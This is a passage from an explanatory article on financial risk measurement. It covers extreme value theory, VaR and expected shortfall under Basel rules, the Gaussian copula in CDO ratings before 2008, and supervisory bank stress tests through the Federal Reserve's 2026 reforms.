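Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses larger than any in the data without assuming a bell curve. The analyst picks a high threshold *u* and studies only the losses above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

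P(L > u + y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ)

Here *y* is the excess over the threshold, *b* sets the scale, and the shape ξ (xi) determines how fat the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/b), which falls quickly as *y* grows. To get the probability of a loss that large on any given day, the analyst multiplies by the share of days on which losses exceeded *u*.

Say a fund has 1,000 days of data, about four years, and lost more than 2% on 50 of them. With *b* at one percentage point, the results for different shapes are:

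| Shape ξ | Expected days in 1,000 with a loss above 5% | Average wait for a loss above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 million years |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 2,400 years |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 39 years |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8 years |

The fund could easily see four or five losses above 5% whether ξ was 0.1 or 0.3, yet the wait for a 20% loss differs by a factor of 60 between the two. The usual standard error for ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N, where N is the number of losses above the threshold. With 50 losses and an estimate of 0.3, the standard error is 0.18, so a 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to about 0.66 and covers every row of the table.

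Lowering the threshold to include 200 losses halves the standard error, but the formula is reliable only far out in the tail, and moderately bad losses may be distributed differently from catastrophic ones. Raising the threshold to leave only the ten worst losses more than doubles the error. Analysts usually try many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate of ξ is stable, which takes considerable judgement. Extreme value theory is still an improvement on the bell curve because it allows for a fat tail and gives an error range.

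### How little data crises leave

Extra years of data, however many, help only so much if the market they describe keeps changing. For this reason, Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller argue in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) that a longer price history would have revealed little about August 2007. The σ of Khandani and Lo's strategy ranged from 0.40% to 1.68% over 12 years. Its behaviour in the previous hedge-fund crisis was no guide either. When Long-Term Capital Management was failing in August 1998, the strategy's worst day was a loss of 1.62%, and it made money over the month.

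Danielsson (2025) puts the frequency of financial crises at 1 in 43 years in *AI and financial stability*. Ten years of prices contain about 2,500 daily observations, but at that rate there is a 79% chance that they include no crisis at all. Nearly all the observations come from the middle of the distribution. Danielsson adds that data on the effect of large sales on prices is missing, and that the reactions of firms and authorities stay hidden until a crisis forces them to act. Those reactions caused much of the damage in August 2007.

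Because there are so few crises to learn from, several models can fit ordinary days equally well but disagree about extreme ones. In *Model Risk of Risk Models* (2016), Danielsson, Kevin James, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer compared the forecasts of standard risk models on the same data and found that they were similar in calm periods but diverged sharply when markets were in distress. A bank that checks one model against another in a quiet year could therefore become far too confident in both.

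### A tool for ordinary days

Defenders of VaR say critics fault it for failing at something it was never designed to do. In the early 1990s, the chairman of JP Morgan wanted one figure each afternoon for how much the bank might lose by the next day. Managers can use such a figure to compare a bond desk with a currency desk and set a limit for each, even if it doesn't describe what would happen in a crash.

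People can check VaR against actual losses, which is true of few other risk estimates in this field. Losses should exceed a correct 99% daily VaR on two or three days in a 250-day year, and the chance of five or more such days is about 11%. If losses really exceed the figure three times as often as they should, that chance rises to 87%, so a year or two of records is usually enough to detect an error that large.

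Not every quantitative manager believed that returns follow a bell curve. Cliff Asness of AQR, one of the firms hit by the August 2007 losses, wrote in a paper quoted by Time that fat tails were already well known and had always affected the size of AQR's bets. Many traders use σ simply as a unit of measurement, without assuming a bell curve.

The defence is sound for daily limits, but bank supervisors also used VaR to set capital requirements, and capital has to absorb losses in a crisis. From the late 1990s, international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital for their trading losses. Supervisors required at least three times the average ten-day VaR. That was a sensible allowance for model error, but when VaR was estimated from calm years, multiplying it still gave a low figure.

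### Expected shortfall in the Basel rules

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, calculated using data from a past period of severe stress. On a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal (2.33σ and 2.34σ). On the fat-tailed curve used earlier, expected shortfall is 11% higher. Much of the protection therefore comes from the stressed data. Banks still use VaR to test their models because checking an average of rare losses takes far more data than counting how often losses exceed a threshold.

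By late 2026 the largest Western banking markets had yet to put this change, part of a package called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), fully into effect:

- In the EU, the rules were due to apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes three years of relief, including a multiplier to offset increases in capital, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. Permanent changes were still under discussion in December, according to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.
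- In the UK, most of the new bank capital rules were due on 1 January 2027, but those for internal market-risk models not until 1 January 2028, according to HM Treasury. The Prudential Regulation Authority was consulting on changes to the model rules in June, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) reports.
- In the US, regulators proposed their version in March 2026. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes it as a move away from banks' internal models towards standardised calculations.

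Expected shortfall directly affects only banks that use their own models, and many may choose not to. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which were already under the new rules, chose the standardised approach. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expected few trading desks to use internal models even after the planned reforms. Under the standardised approach, supervisors set the risk weights and correlations in advance. Unlike the σ of 2006, these numbers don't shrink after a few quiet years, but they also don't reflect how many other firms hold the same positions.

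## Mortgage securities: the chance of many defaults at once

Traders in August 2007 could use thousands of daily prices to estimate how their shares moved together, but mortgage investors had much less data. A borrower defaults once or not at all, and securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) dated only from the 1990s. US house prices had risen almost continuously since then. Even so, by mid-2007 about 37,000 US securities backed by pools of debt carried the top credit rating, AAA. Their safety depended on the debts in each pool not defaulting together.

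### Turning risky loans into AAA securities

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) holds a pool of loans or bonds. Investors buy layers of the pool, called tranches, and the CDO pays them in order of seniority. The junior tranche takes the first losses. Once it is worthless, the mezzanine tranche starts to lose money. The senior tranche loses money only after the mezzanine tranche is worthless too.

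Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. If the bonds are pooled and the pool is split into two equal layers, the senior layer loses money only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the bonds always default together. With three independent bonds and three equal layers, the chances of default from the junior layer to the senior are 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in layers safer than the original bonds.

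A bank can repeat this process with the risky layers. The junior layer of the two-bond pool fails 19% of the time. If the bank combines it with an identical layer from a separate pool and splits the pair into new senior and junior layers, the new senior layer fails only when both old layers do, or 3.6% of the time. This structure is called a CDO-squared. Banks did something similar with subprime mortgages. They bundled the mortgages into bonds, then bundled the middling layers of those bonds, often rated BBB, into CDOs with large AAA layers.

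### The one-factor Gaussian copula

To rate such a layer, an agency needs the probability that many loans default at once. A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. The Gaussian copula does this with bell curves. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) credits Oldrich Vasicek with the first such model in finance and David Li with explicitly introducing copula functions, which he took from actuarial science.

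In the simplest version, each loan *i* gets a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is the state of the economy, which all the loans share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve, and they are independent of each other. The correlation between any two scores is ρ. If p is the loan's probability of default and Φ the cumulative bell curve, the loan defaults when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p). Once the economy has turned out at some value m, the probability of default becomes:

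p(m) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ) )

With p at 5% and ρ at 0.2, about 3% of loans default in a middling economy (m = 0), and 20% default when the economy is two standard deviations below that. In a very large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(m). The chance that this share exceeds some level x is therefore:

P(share > x) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

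Suppose that lenders recover half of every defaulted loan and that the senior layer is safe until the pool has lost 12% of its value. It then loses money only if more than 24% of the loans default. Keeping p at 5% and changing only the correlation gives:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that the senior layer loses money |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically zero |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 106,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 970 |
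| 0.2 | about 1 in 85 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 37 |

The average loss on the pool is 2.5% in every row, but the senior layer's risk rises more than a thousandfold when the correlation increases from 0.05 to 0.2. M is a shared cause, like the flood in the three-safeguards example, and ρ determines how strongly it affects the loans.

### Tail dependence

Two variables have tail dependence if, as one takes ever more extreme values, the chance that the other is equally extreme settles at some level above zero. For low scores, the measure is:

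λ = the limit, as q falls to 0, of P(X₂ is in its worst fraction q, given that X₁ is in its worst fraction q)

Under a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, λ is zero. For example, if two loans' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and one score is in its worst 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its worst 5% too. That chance falls to 13% for the worst 1%, 5% for the worst 0.1%, and 2% for the worst 0.01%.

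This is because a bad score for one loan lowers the expected score of the other only part of the way. If the first score is x, the second is centred on ρx, and to be as low as x it must fall a further |x|√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.2 standard deviations when x is −2 and 3.5 when x is −6. The probability of such a fall approaches zero as x decreases. Under a copula based on Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance that one loan defaults if the other does levels off at about 25% as defaults become rarer.

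Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002) had explained the danger in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* years before the crisis. Correlation is a natural measure of dependence for normal distributions and a wider family related to them, but it can mislead for other distributions. Two portfolios can contain the same individual risks with the same correlation, yet extreme losses can occur together far more often in one than in the other.

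This criticism is correct but easily overstated for mortgages. A default with a 5% probability isn't far out in the tail, and the table above shows that a Gaussian copula can produce plenty of senior losses if ρ is high enough. Choosing too low a correlation is therefore a separate mistake from choosing the wrong copula.

### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years. In every pool, the junior layer took the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine layer the next 6% and the senior layer the rest. They then built a CDO-squared from the 40 mezzanine layers, divided it at the same points, and rated everything using the historical default rates of Fitch, a rating agency. Finally, they changed one input at a time:

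| Layer | Original rating | Correlation raised from 20% to 60% | Default probability raised to 7.5% | Default probability raised to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, senior | AAA | BBB− | AAA | A+ |
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB− | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | C | BBB− | too low to rate |

(Their correlations are not on the same scale as ρ above. Their results fit the formula only if 20% is the value of √ρ, which makes ρ just 0.04.)

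The mezzanine layer of the CDO-squared is alarmingly sensitive to the default probability. An increase from 5% to 7.5% would lower the underlying bonds only from BB+ to BB−, but it would lower this layer from AAA to the edge of investment grade. At a default probability of 10%, the layer would lose half its expected payoff.

Even this simulation understates the risk, because Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. The AAA rating depends on that assumption. If all 40 pools behaved alike, their mezzanine layers would all take losses together about 2% of the time, and combining them would protect nobody. Subprime pools did have a lot in common, including when lenders made the loans and their exposure to house prices.

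### Expected defaults and what happened

Fitch's historical record implied that 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds and 7.26% of BBB− ones would default within ten years. Agencies used the same scale for CDOs. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA layers it had rated in CDOs built from mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities. Of 30 AAA layers in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 ended up with junk ratings. A downgrade isn't a default, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Fitch's, but bonds with a 1 in 500 chance of defaulting within a decade should not fall to junk in such numbers within about a year.

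The original mortgage bonds had a more mixed record. An index of BBB bonds from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008, but AAA mortgage bonds had lost less than 6% on average by 2013. This roughly matches the simulation, where the senior layer of a simple CDO loses little even when its rating falls, while the second round of packaging turns small errors into large losses.

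### Why sceptics kept using the model

Some of the people running these models were critical of them even before the crisis. In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) report that they and a colleague interviewed 114 people in and around the market, 29 of them before the crisis, when hindsight could not have affected their answers. Five of the bank and hedge-fund modellers interviewed in that early period gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical, including some who had helped develop it.

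Their main complaint was that the model didn't fit market prices. A pool should have one correlation, whichever layer an investor buys, but the modellers had to enter a different correlation for each layer to reproduce those prices. One of them called it an elaborate way of interpolating between prices rather than a model.

They kept using it because their banks were organized around it. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted the bank to record the expected profit immediately, so that it counted towards that year's bonus. Auditors would allow this only if the bank valued the deal with a model they recognized, and risk managers used the same standard model to check whether the trader had hedged properly. A trader who hedged with a better model would have appeared to be hedging wrongly, perhaps for years. J.P. Morgan's staff had developed the standard version, but the bank adopted it for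 its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else had.

The market also had a warning in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's (S&P) cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Many hedge funds held similar bets on CDO layers. According to the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed, one large fund began to sell, prices moved against the others, and they tried to sell too, much as the stock funds would two years later. On some days the standard model could not match market prices at any correlation, but banks kept using it after the trouble passed.

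### Did one formula cause the crisis?

The journalist Felix Salmon made that charge famous in *Recipe for Disaster*, an article that *Wired* magazine ran under the line "The Formula that Killed Wall Street". Salmon (2009) called Li's formula instrumental in the losses that brought the financial system to its knees.

S&P's CDO software, introduced in 2001, belonged to the same family of models. It used a correlation of 0.3 for two bonds backed by the same kind of debt, such as subprime mortgages, the same as for two companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears report that S&P had little data to support the number and relied largely on judgement. Such modest correlations let banks turn BBB mortgage bonds into CDOs with very large AAA layers. Those CDOs cost Citigroup $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

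But Li's own contribution mattered little. The agencies had only partly moved from older, simpler models to the kind he introduced. The bank departments that used the full copula every day dealt mostly in corporate debt, and although some lost about a billion dollars, a global bank can survive a loss of that size.

The agencies also got the default probabilities wrong, and no choice of copula would have corrected that. In the earlier example, with ρ at 0.1, the senior layer loses money 0.1% of the time. Doubling the correlation raises that to 1.2%, while doubling each loan's default probability raises it to 2.7%. Doing both raises it to 7.3%. The agencies estimated default probabilities from years of rising house prices. One group of analysts rated the mortgage bonds, and another group took those ratings as given when rating the CDOs.

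Incentives were also a problem. Banks paid for the ratings and could download the agencies' software to check in advance how a deal would be rated. Two of the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding assets that would still give a deal a large AAA layer. High yields usually mean high risk, so the programs were in effect searching for risks that the ratings missed. An analyst at one agency wrote in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission report that Coval and colleagues quote. A better formula would have helped a little, but bankers would have looked for gaps in it too.

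### What if house prices fall?

Several firms did ask that question before the crisis. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012), in a passage reproduced by Econlib, describes a 2005 report by the bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman's analysts estimated that subprime pools would lose 11.1% if house prices stayed flat for a few years and 17.1% in a "meltdown" with prices falling 5% a year. They gave the meltdown a 5% probability.

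Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, also found that analysts across the industry mostly understood how disastrous falling house prices would be, but thought a fall unlikely. National house prices had not dropped since the Great Depression.

S&P also ran stress tests, and Asset Securitization Report covered two of them. In the earlier one, described in *S&P finds positive results from bubble scenario stress test*, only the lowest-rated mortgage bonds defaulted, and subprime loans from 2005 lost 5.82%. In the later one, which assumed a 20% fall in national home prices, the subprime bond rated BBB− defaulted and the BBB bond dropped to junk.

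That second result should have worried anyone who owned a CDO made of such bonds. A BBB− mortgage bond is a thin layer, so it can quickly lose everything once losses in its pool pass a certain point. A national fall in house prices would hit these bonds in many pools at once, leaving little for the CDO's AAA investors. To justify a ten-year default rate of 0.19%, an agency would have had to put the chance of such a fall within a decade below about 1 in 500. Lehman's analysts had put the chance of a fall of about 14% in three years at 1 in 20. An agency could have made this check by following the scenario from the mortgage bonds up to the CDOs, without a copula or an estimate of correlation.

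Outsiders could learn something about this risk by asking a rating agency. On a call in March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen to its subprime ratings if house prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. By the firm's account, Fitch replied that its models "would break down completely" and that the damage at 2% might reach the AA or AAA layers.

Exploring scenarios would therefore have helped only if people had acted on the results, and a low probability was a reason not to act. Even in October 2007, when house prices were already falling, S&P projected a total drop of 11% from the peak, according to Calculated Risk (2007). Prices eventually fell by about 27%.

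## Bank stress tests since 2009: one severe scenario for everyone

Bank supervisors can make banks prepare for a fall in house prices, unlike the analysts at Lehman and S&P, who could only work out its effects. In February 2009, US supervisors gave the 19 largest American banks the same scenario, a deeper recession than forecasters expected, and required any bank that came out short of capital to raise more. Supervisors in the US and Europe have run similar tests regularly since then.

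### From a recession to a capital ratio

The main result of such a test is a bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio:

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital / risk-weighted assets

CET1 capital is essentially shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses before any lender to the bank loses money. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage that the rules set according to its risk. In the US, Treasury bonds count at 0%, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%, as the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains. A bank whose assets are $100 billion of each has $150 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it has $15 billion of CET1 capital, its CET1 ratio is 10%, although its capital is 5% of its total assets.

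The ordinary, or forward, stress test starts from a scenario and estimates the resulting losses. The supervisor sets paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over about two years. Loss models then estimate how many borrowers would default and how far the bank's securities would fall in value. Other models project the bank's income from its continuing business. The supervisor adds this income to the bank's capital, subtracts the losses and recalculates the capital ratio.

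If the bank above lost $12 billion and earned $6 billion in the scenario, its capital would fall to $9 billion and its ratio to 6%, above the US minimum of 4.5%. If it lost $15 billion instead, its ratio would fall to 4% and it would fail the test.

### The US test of 2009

The Federal Reserve and other agencies used two scenarios. Forecasters' average expectations supplied the baseline, and supervisors wrote a "more adverse" alternative. The figures come from *Fed divulges process behind bank stress tests* (2009) and American Banker's *Treasury Unveils Stress Tests for Extreme Slump*:

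| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | +2.1% | −3.3% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Actual unemployment was higher than in the adverse scenario in 2009, averaging 9.3%, but lower in 2010, at 9.6%. House prices fell much less in 2009 than in either scenario.

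Under the adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose $599 billion over two years, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than US banks suffered in the worst years of the 1930s. Each bank had to finish 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, with common equity measured much as CET1 is now.

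Regions, a bank based in Alabama, started with $7.6 billion of common equity. The Fed projected $9.2 billion of losses and $3.3 billion of income and reserves to absorb them. That left $1.7 billion, or 1.5% of the bank's $116.3 billion of risk-weighted assets. Reaching 4% required $4.7 billion, so Regions was short by about $3 billion. The Fed's fuller calculation, which included taxes and dividends on preferred shares, put the shortfall at $2.9 billion.

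Ten banks were short of capital by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, share conversions and better earnings in early 2009 had already reduced the shortfall to $75 billion by the time the Fed published the results in May. By November the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). It also reported the Fed's claim that the results had helped increase public confidence.

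The claim is plausible but hard to test, because the Treasury had offered capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so investors learned both how large the capital gaps were and that the government would fill them. In 2010 Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would have gaps, but not how large the gaps would be. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), two Fed economists, studied how market prices react to US stress test results and found that investors also treat the results as news about how resilient banks are.

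### Four failures

Several institutions collapsed soon after passing a supervisory test, and one large bank failed before its first:

| Institution | Last supervisory test | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | Passed | Outdated loss model and too mild a scenario |
| Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, November 2010 | Passed in July 2010 | Estimated losses too low |
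| Dexia, October 2011 | Passed in July 2011 | Wrong risk |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | None | Bank outside the test, and scenarios with the wrong risk |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed US mortgages, faced a stress test years before the big banks did. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, calculated whether each could survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large moves in interest rates. Both still passed in 2008, a few months before the government took control of them. The government eventually put about $190 billion into the two companies.

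In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two faults. The regulator never updated the equations while the rule was in force, even as mortgage lending changed, and it assumed too small a fall in house prices. Either fault alone would have made the projected losses too low.

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Both Irish banks in the test passed, but Anglo Irish Bank, which cost Irish taxpayers the most, was not tested. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the country's central bank had the investment firm BlackRock examine the banks' loan records, then told the two that had passed to raise €18.5 billion. The central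 bank set a higher pass mark than the European test, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests the European test badly underestimated losses on Irish property loans.

The European Banking Authority ran the next test, in July 2011, and found a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with a core capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Within three months it needed a government rescue. Dexia had borrowed for short periods to buy long-term bonds, and its lenders stopped renewing the loans. The test assumed that banks' borrowing costs would rise, but the pass mark measured capital, not whether a bank could still borrow.

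Doubts about government bonds made Dexia's problem worse. The test had not valued most of those bonds at market prices. That October the Authority did so, raised the required ratio to 9%, and put the shortfall at €106 billion.

### Silicon Valley Bank and falling interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion of assets at the end of 2022. Under rules the Fed adopted in 2019, after Congress had relaxed the law, US banks of its size faced the supervisory stress test only every other year. The bank crossed the $100 billion threshold in 2021. Because of a transition period, its first test would have been in 2024, but the bank collapsed in March 2023.

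An earlier test probably wouldn't have helped. In the 2022 scenario, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from about 1.5% to 0.75%. In reality, the Fed raised short-term rates above 4% that year to fight inflation, and the ten-year yield ended the year at about 3.9%. Rates also fell in the scenario published in February 2023, a month before the failure.

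The direction of rates mattered because existing bonds lose value when rates rise. The percentage change in a bond's price is roughly the change in rates multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure in years of how far off its payments are. Silicon Valley Bank had about $91 billion of bonds it planned to hold to maturity, with a duration of about six years. By this rule, those bonds would have gained about $4 billion in the 2022 scenario. With the actual rise in rates, they would have lost about $13 billion, close to the $15 billion the bank reported and not far below its total equity of $16 billion.

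The bank might have passed even a test with rising rates. The accounting rules left losses on these bonds out of CET1 capital unless the bank sold the bonds, so its CET1 ratio was still about 12% at the end of 2022. To catch the problem, the Fed would have had to test the bank earlier, choose a scenario with rising rates, and ask what would happen if depositors left and forced the bank to sell. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day.

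According to the Fed's review of the failure, the bank failed its own stress tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and it changed its assumptions to make the risk look smaller instead of fixing the problem.

### Poor early warning

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) argued in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* that macro stress tests are poorly suited to finding weaknesses in calm times but can work well for managing a crisis. Before a crisis, borrowers are paying on time and property prices are high, so banks look safe and models fitted to recent data project small losses. By early 2009, supervisors knew that mortgages were the problem, and the main question was how much capital banks needed to raise.

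An earlier comparison with history gives some support to this view. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, ran simple stress tests for a large sample of past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, most scenarios built from past data were milder than what followed. Stress tests also start with a recession and calculate the damage to banks, but in many crises the banks got into trouble before the recession. The statistical links between the economy and bank losses tended to break down as well.

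A stress test can be useful without predicting the next crisis, because a bank with enough capital for a severe recession also has some protection against large losses of almost any other kind. The largest US banks raised a great deal of capital after 2009. But capital doesn't help much in a run on deposits, and the ratio used to measure it can leave out real losses, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. Supervisors also mostly calculate each bank's losses separately, leaving out the effects of many firms selling at once. The Bank of England later tried to include those effects.

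### When banks can predict the result

Repeating a similar scenario every year also makes the results predictable. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve’s Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared four rounds of US results and found that the losses projected for individual banks in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated. Anyone with the 2013 results could have predicted most of the differences between banks in 2014.

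Predictable results aren't necessarily a fault, since a bank whose loans have hardly changed should lose about as much in one deep recession as in another. American Banker's *The Fed stress tests have become too predictable* reports that the results became predictable partly because the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilized. But a predictable test adds little information, and a bank that knows which assets do well in it has a reason to buy more of them. If every large bank does this, they all become more exposed to risks the scenario leaves out.

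Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios. In those years, the Fed also used a milder recession, the "adverse" scenario, alongside its severe one. In 2015 the adverse scenario included rising inflation and rapidly rising interest rates. Congress dropped the requirement for it in 2018.

### Does a scenario need a probability?

Jeremy Berkowitz, then an economist at the Fed, argued in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999) that a bank cannot compare a scenario with its other risks unless it knows how likely the scenario is. A $10 billion loss that happens once in 1,000 years costs $10 million a year on average, while a $4 billion loss that happens once in 50 years costs $80 million. A bank that knows only the size of each loss would probably prepare for the larger one.

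Berkowitz proposed giving each scenario a probability and mixing it into the distribution of losses that the bank already uses. If the scenario has probability α, and f stands for the density of losses *L*, then:

f_combined(L) = (1 − α) × f_ordinary(L) + α × f_scenario(L)

Suppose a bank's ordinary yearly losses follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 billion. Its 99.5% value at risk is $2.6 billion. Suppose the bank also faces a scenario that would cost $10 billion. If that scenario has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, value at risk rises only to $2.7 billion, but with a 1% chance it rises to $10 billion. The result depends almost entirely on α, the scenario's yearly probability, and no bank has enough history to tell a 1-in-100-year event from a 1-in-1,000-year one.

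Riccardo Rebonato accepted that such probabilities couldn't be estimated from the data, and in *Coherent Stress Testing* (2010) he proposed that experts estimate them by judgement. The experts break the scenario into a chain of causes and judge how likely each event is once the previous one has happened. For instance, they might give inflation a 1 in 10 chance of surging, interest rates a 1 in 4 chance of rising steeply after that, and large depositors a 1 in 5 chance of then withdrawing their money in a run. Multiplying these gives the whole scenario a probability of 1 in 200, which already accounts for the dependence between the events.

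The result can still be far off. If all three estimates are too low by a factor of two, the true probability is 1 in 25, and if all three are twice as high as they should be, it is 1 in 1,600. Rebonato wanted only rough orders of magnitude, and even those can help a bank spot a bad decision, such as ignoring a scenario that its own experts think is fairly likely.

Supervisors answer that they are testing whether banks would survive the scenario. The Fed called its 2009 estimates the product of a "what-if" exercise, and in its 2026 announcement it warned readers not to treat the scenarios as predictions (Federal Reserve, 2026).

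That answer is less convincing when the test sets capital requirements every year, because someone has to decide how severe the scenario should be. In the Fed's scenarios unemployment rises to at least 10%, which has happened in three periods since the Second World War (1982–83, 2009 and 2020), or about once every 27 years. In the 2026 scenario house prices also fall by 30% and share prices by 58%, and the full combination has no such record. Choosing a single scenario also means ranking it above the alternatives. In early 2022, with inflation above 7%, a supervisor could see that interest rates might rise without knowing the precise probability.

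### The Fed's changes of 2025 and 2026

In the US, the test result feeds into a capital requirement called the stress capital buffer:

Buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of dividends)

Dividends are measured here as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The bank must hold this buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum, and the eight US banks most important to the global financial system must also hold a surcharge.

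In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it invited comments on its loss models and scenarios. It then froze the buffers until 2027 so that it could correct the models. The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by a 6–1 vote, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will now ask for comments on the models and scenarios every year, and averaging will begin with the 2028 test.

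Large banks had long complained that they couldn't see how the Fed arrived at their requirements. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest banks, points to research showing that different modelling assumptions can give very different results. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also makes it easier for banks to choose assets whose risk the models underestimate, as bankers did before 2008 after downloading the rating agencies' software.

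Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator had published its model too. In an earlier paper, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), Frame and colleagues called that model a "fully disclosed stress test that failed spectacularly". Disclosure didn't prevent the failure, though it may not have caused it. Yearly comments could help the Fed avoid leaving its own models unchanged for years, provided they don't come mainly from banks that want lower requirements.

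Averaging makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. Suppose a bank's projected fall is 1.6 percentage points one year and 4 the next, and its dividends add 0.8. Under the old rule, its buffer would rise to 4.8%. With averaging, it rises to only 3.6%, and reaches 4.8% a year later if the next test gives the same result. This delay is useful if the jump was random, but if the risk has increased, the bank has too little capital for a year.

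The Levy Economics Institute's note argues that the scenario is a bigger problem. In the June 2026 test, the combined CET1 ratio of 32 banks fell 1.6 points, from 12.8% to 11.2%, compared with a fall of 2.8 points in 2024. The Federal Reserve (2026) gives higher projected interest income as one reason for the smaller fall. The note objects that the test counts the income banks earn from high rates but not all the losses those rates cause on their bonds. The test again left out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. The Fed assumed instead that rates would fall, with the ten-year yield dropping from about 4.1% to 2.3%.

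The Fed studied that combination in 2024, in exploratory scenarios it ran alongside the main test. Two of them combined a recession with rising inflation and interest rates and depositors demanding higher returns. Others included the failure of five large hedge funds. In 2025 the Fed added a shock to lenders outside the banking system. It published only aggregate results, and none of them affected any bank's capital requirement.

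In *Stress Tests and Policy*, Feldberg and Metrick favour using severe scenarios in this way outside a crisis, to learn about new risks without forcing sudden changes in individual banks' capital. The Fed can try unfamiliar scenarios with less resistance from banks if the results are kept separate from capital requirements. But a bank with a bad result can then leave its capital as it is, unless a supervisor uses other powers to make it act.

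## The European Central Bank's 2026 test: working backwards from a loss

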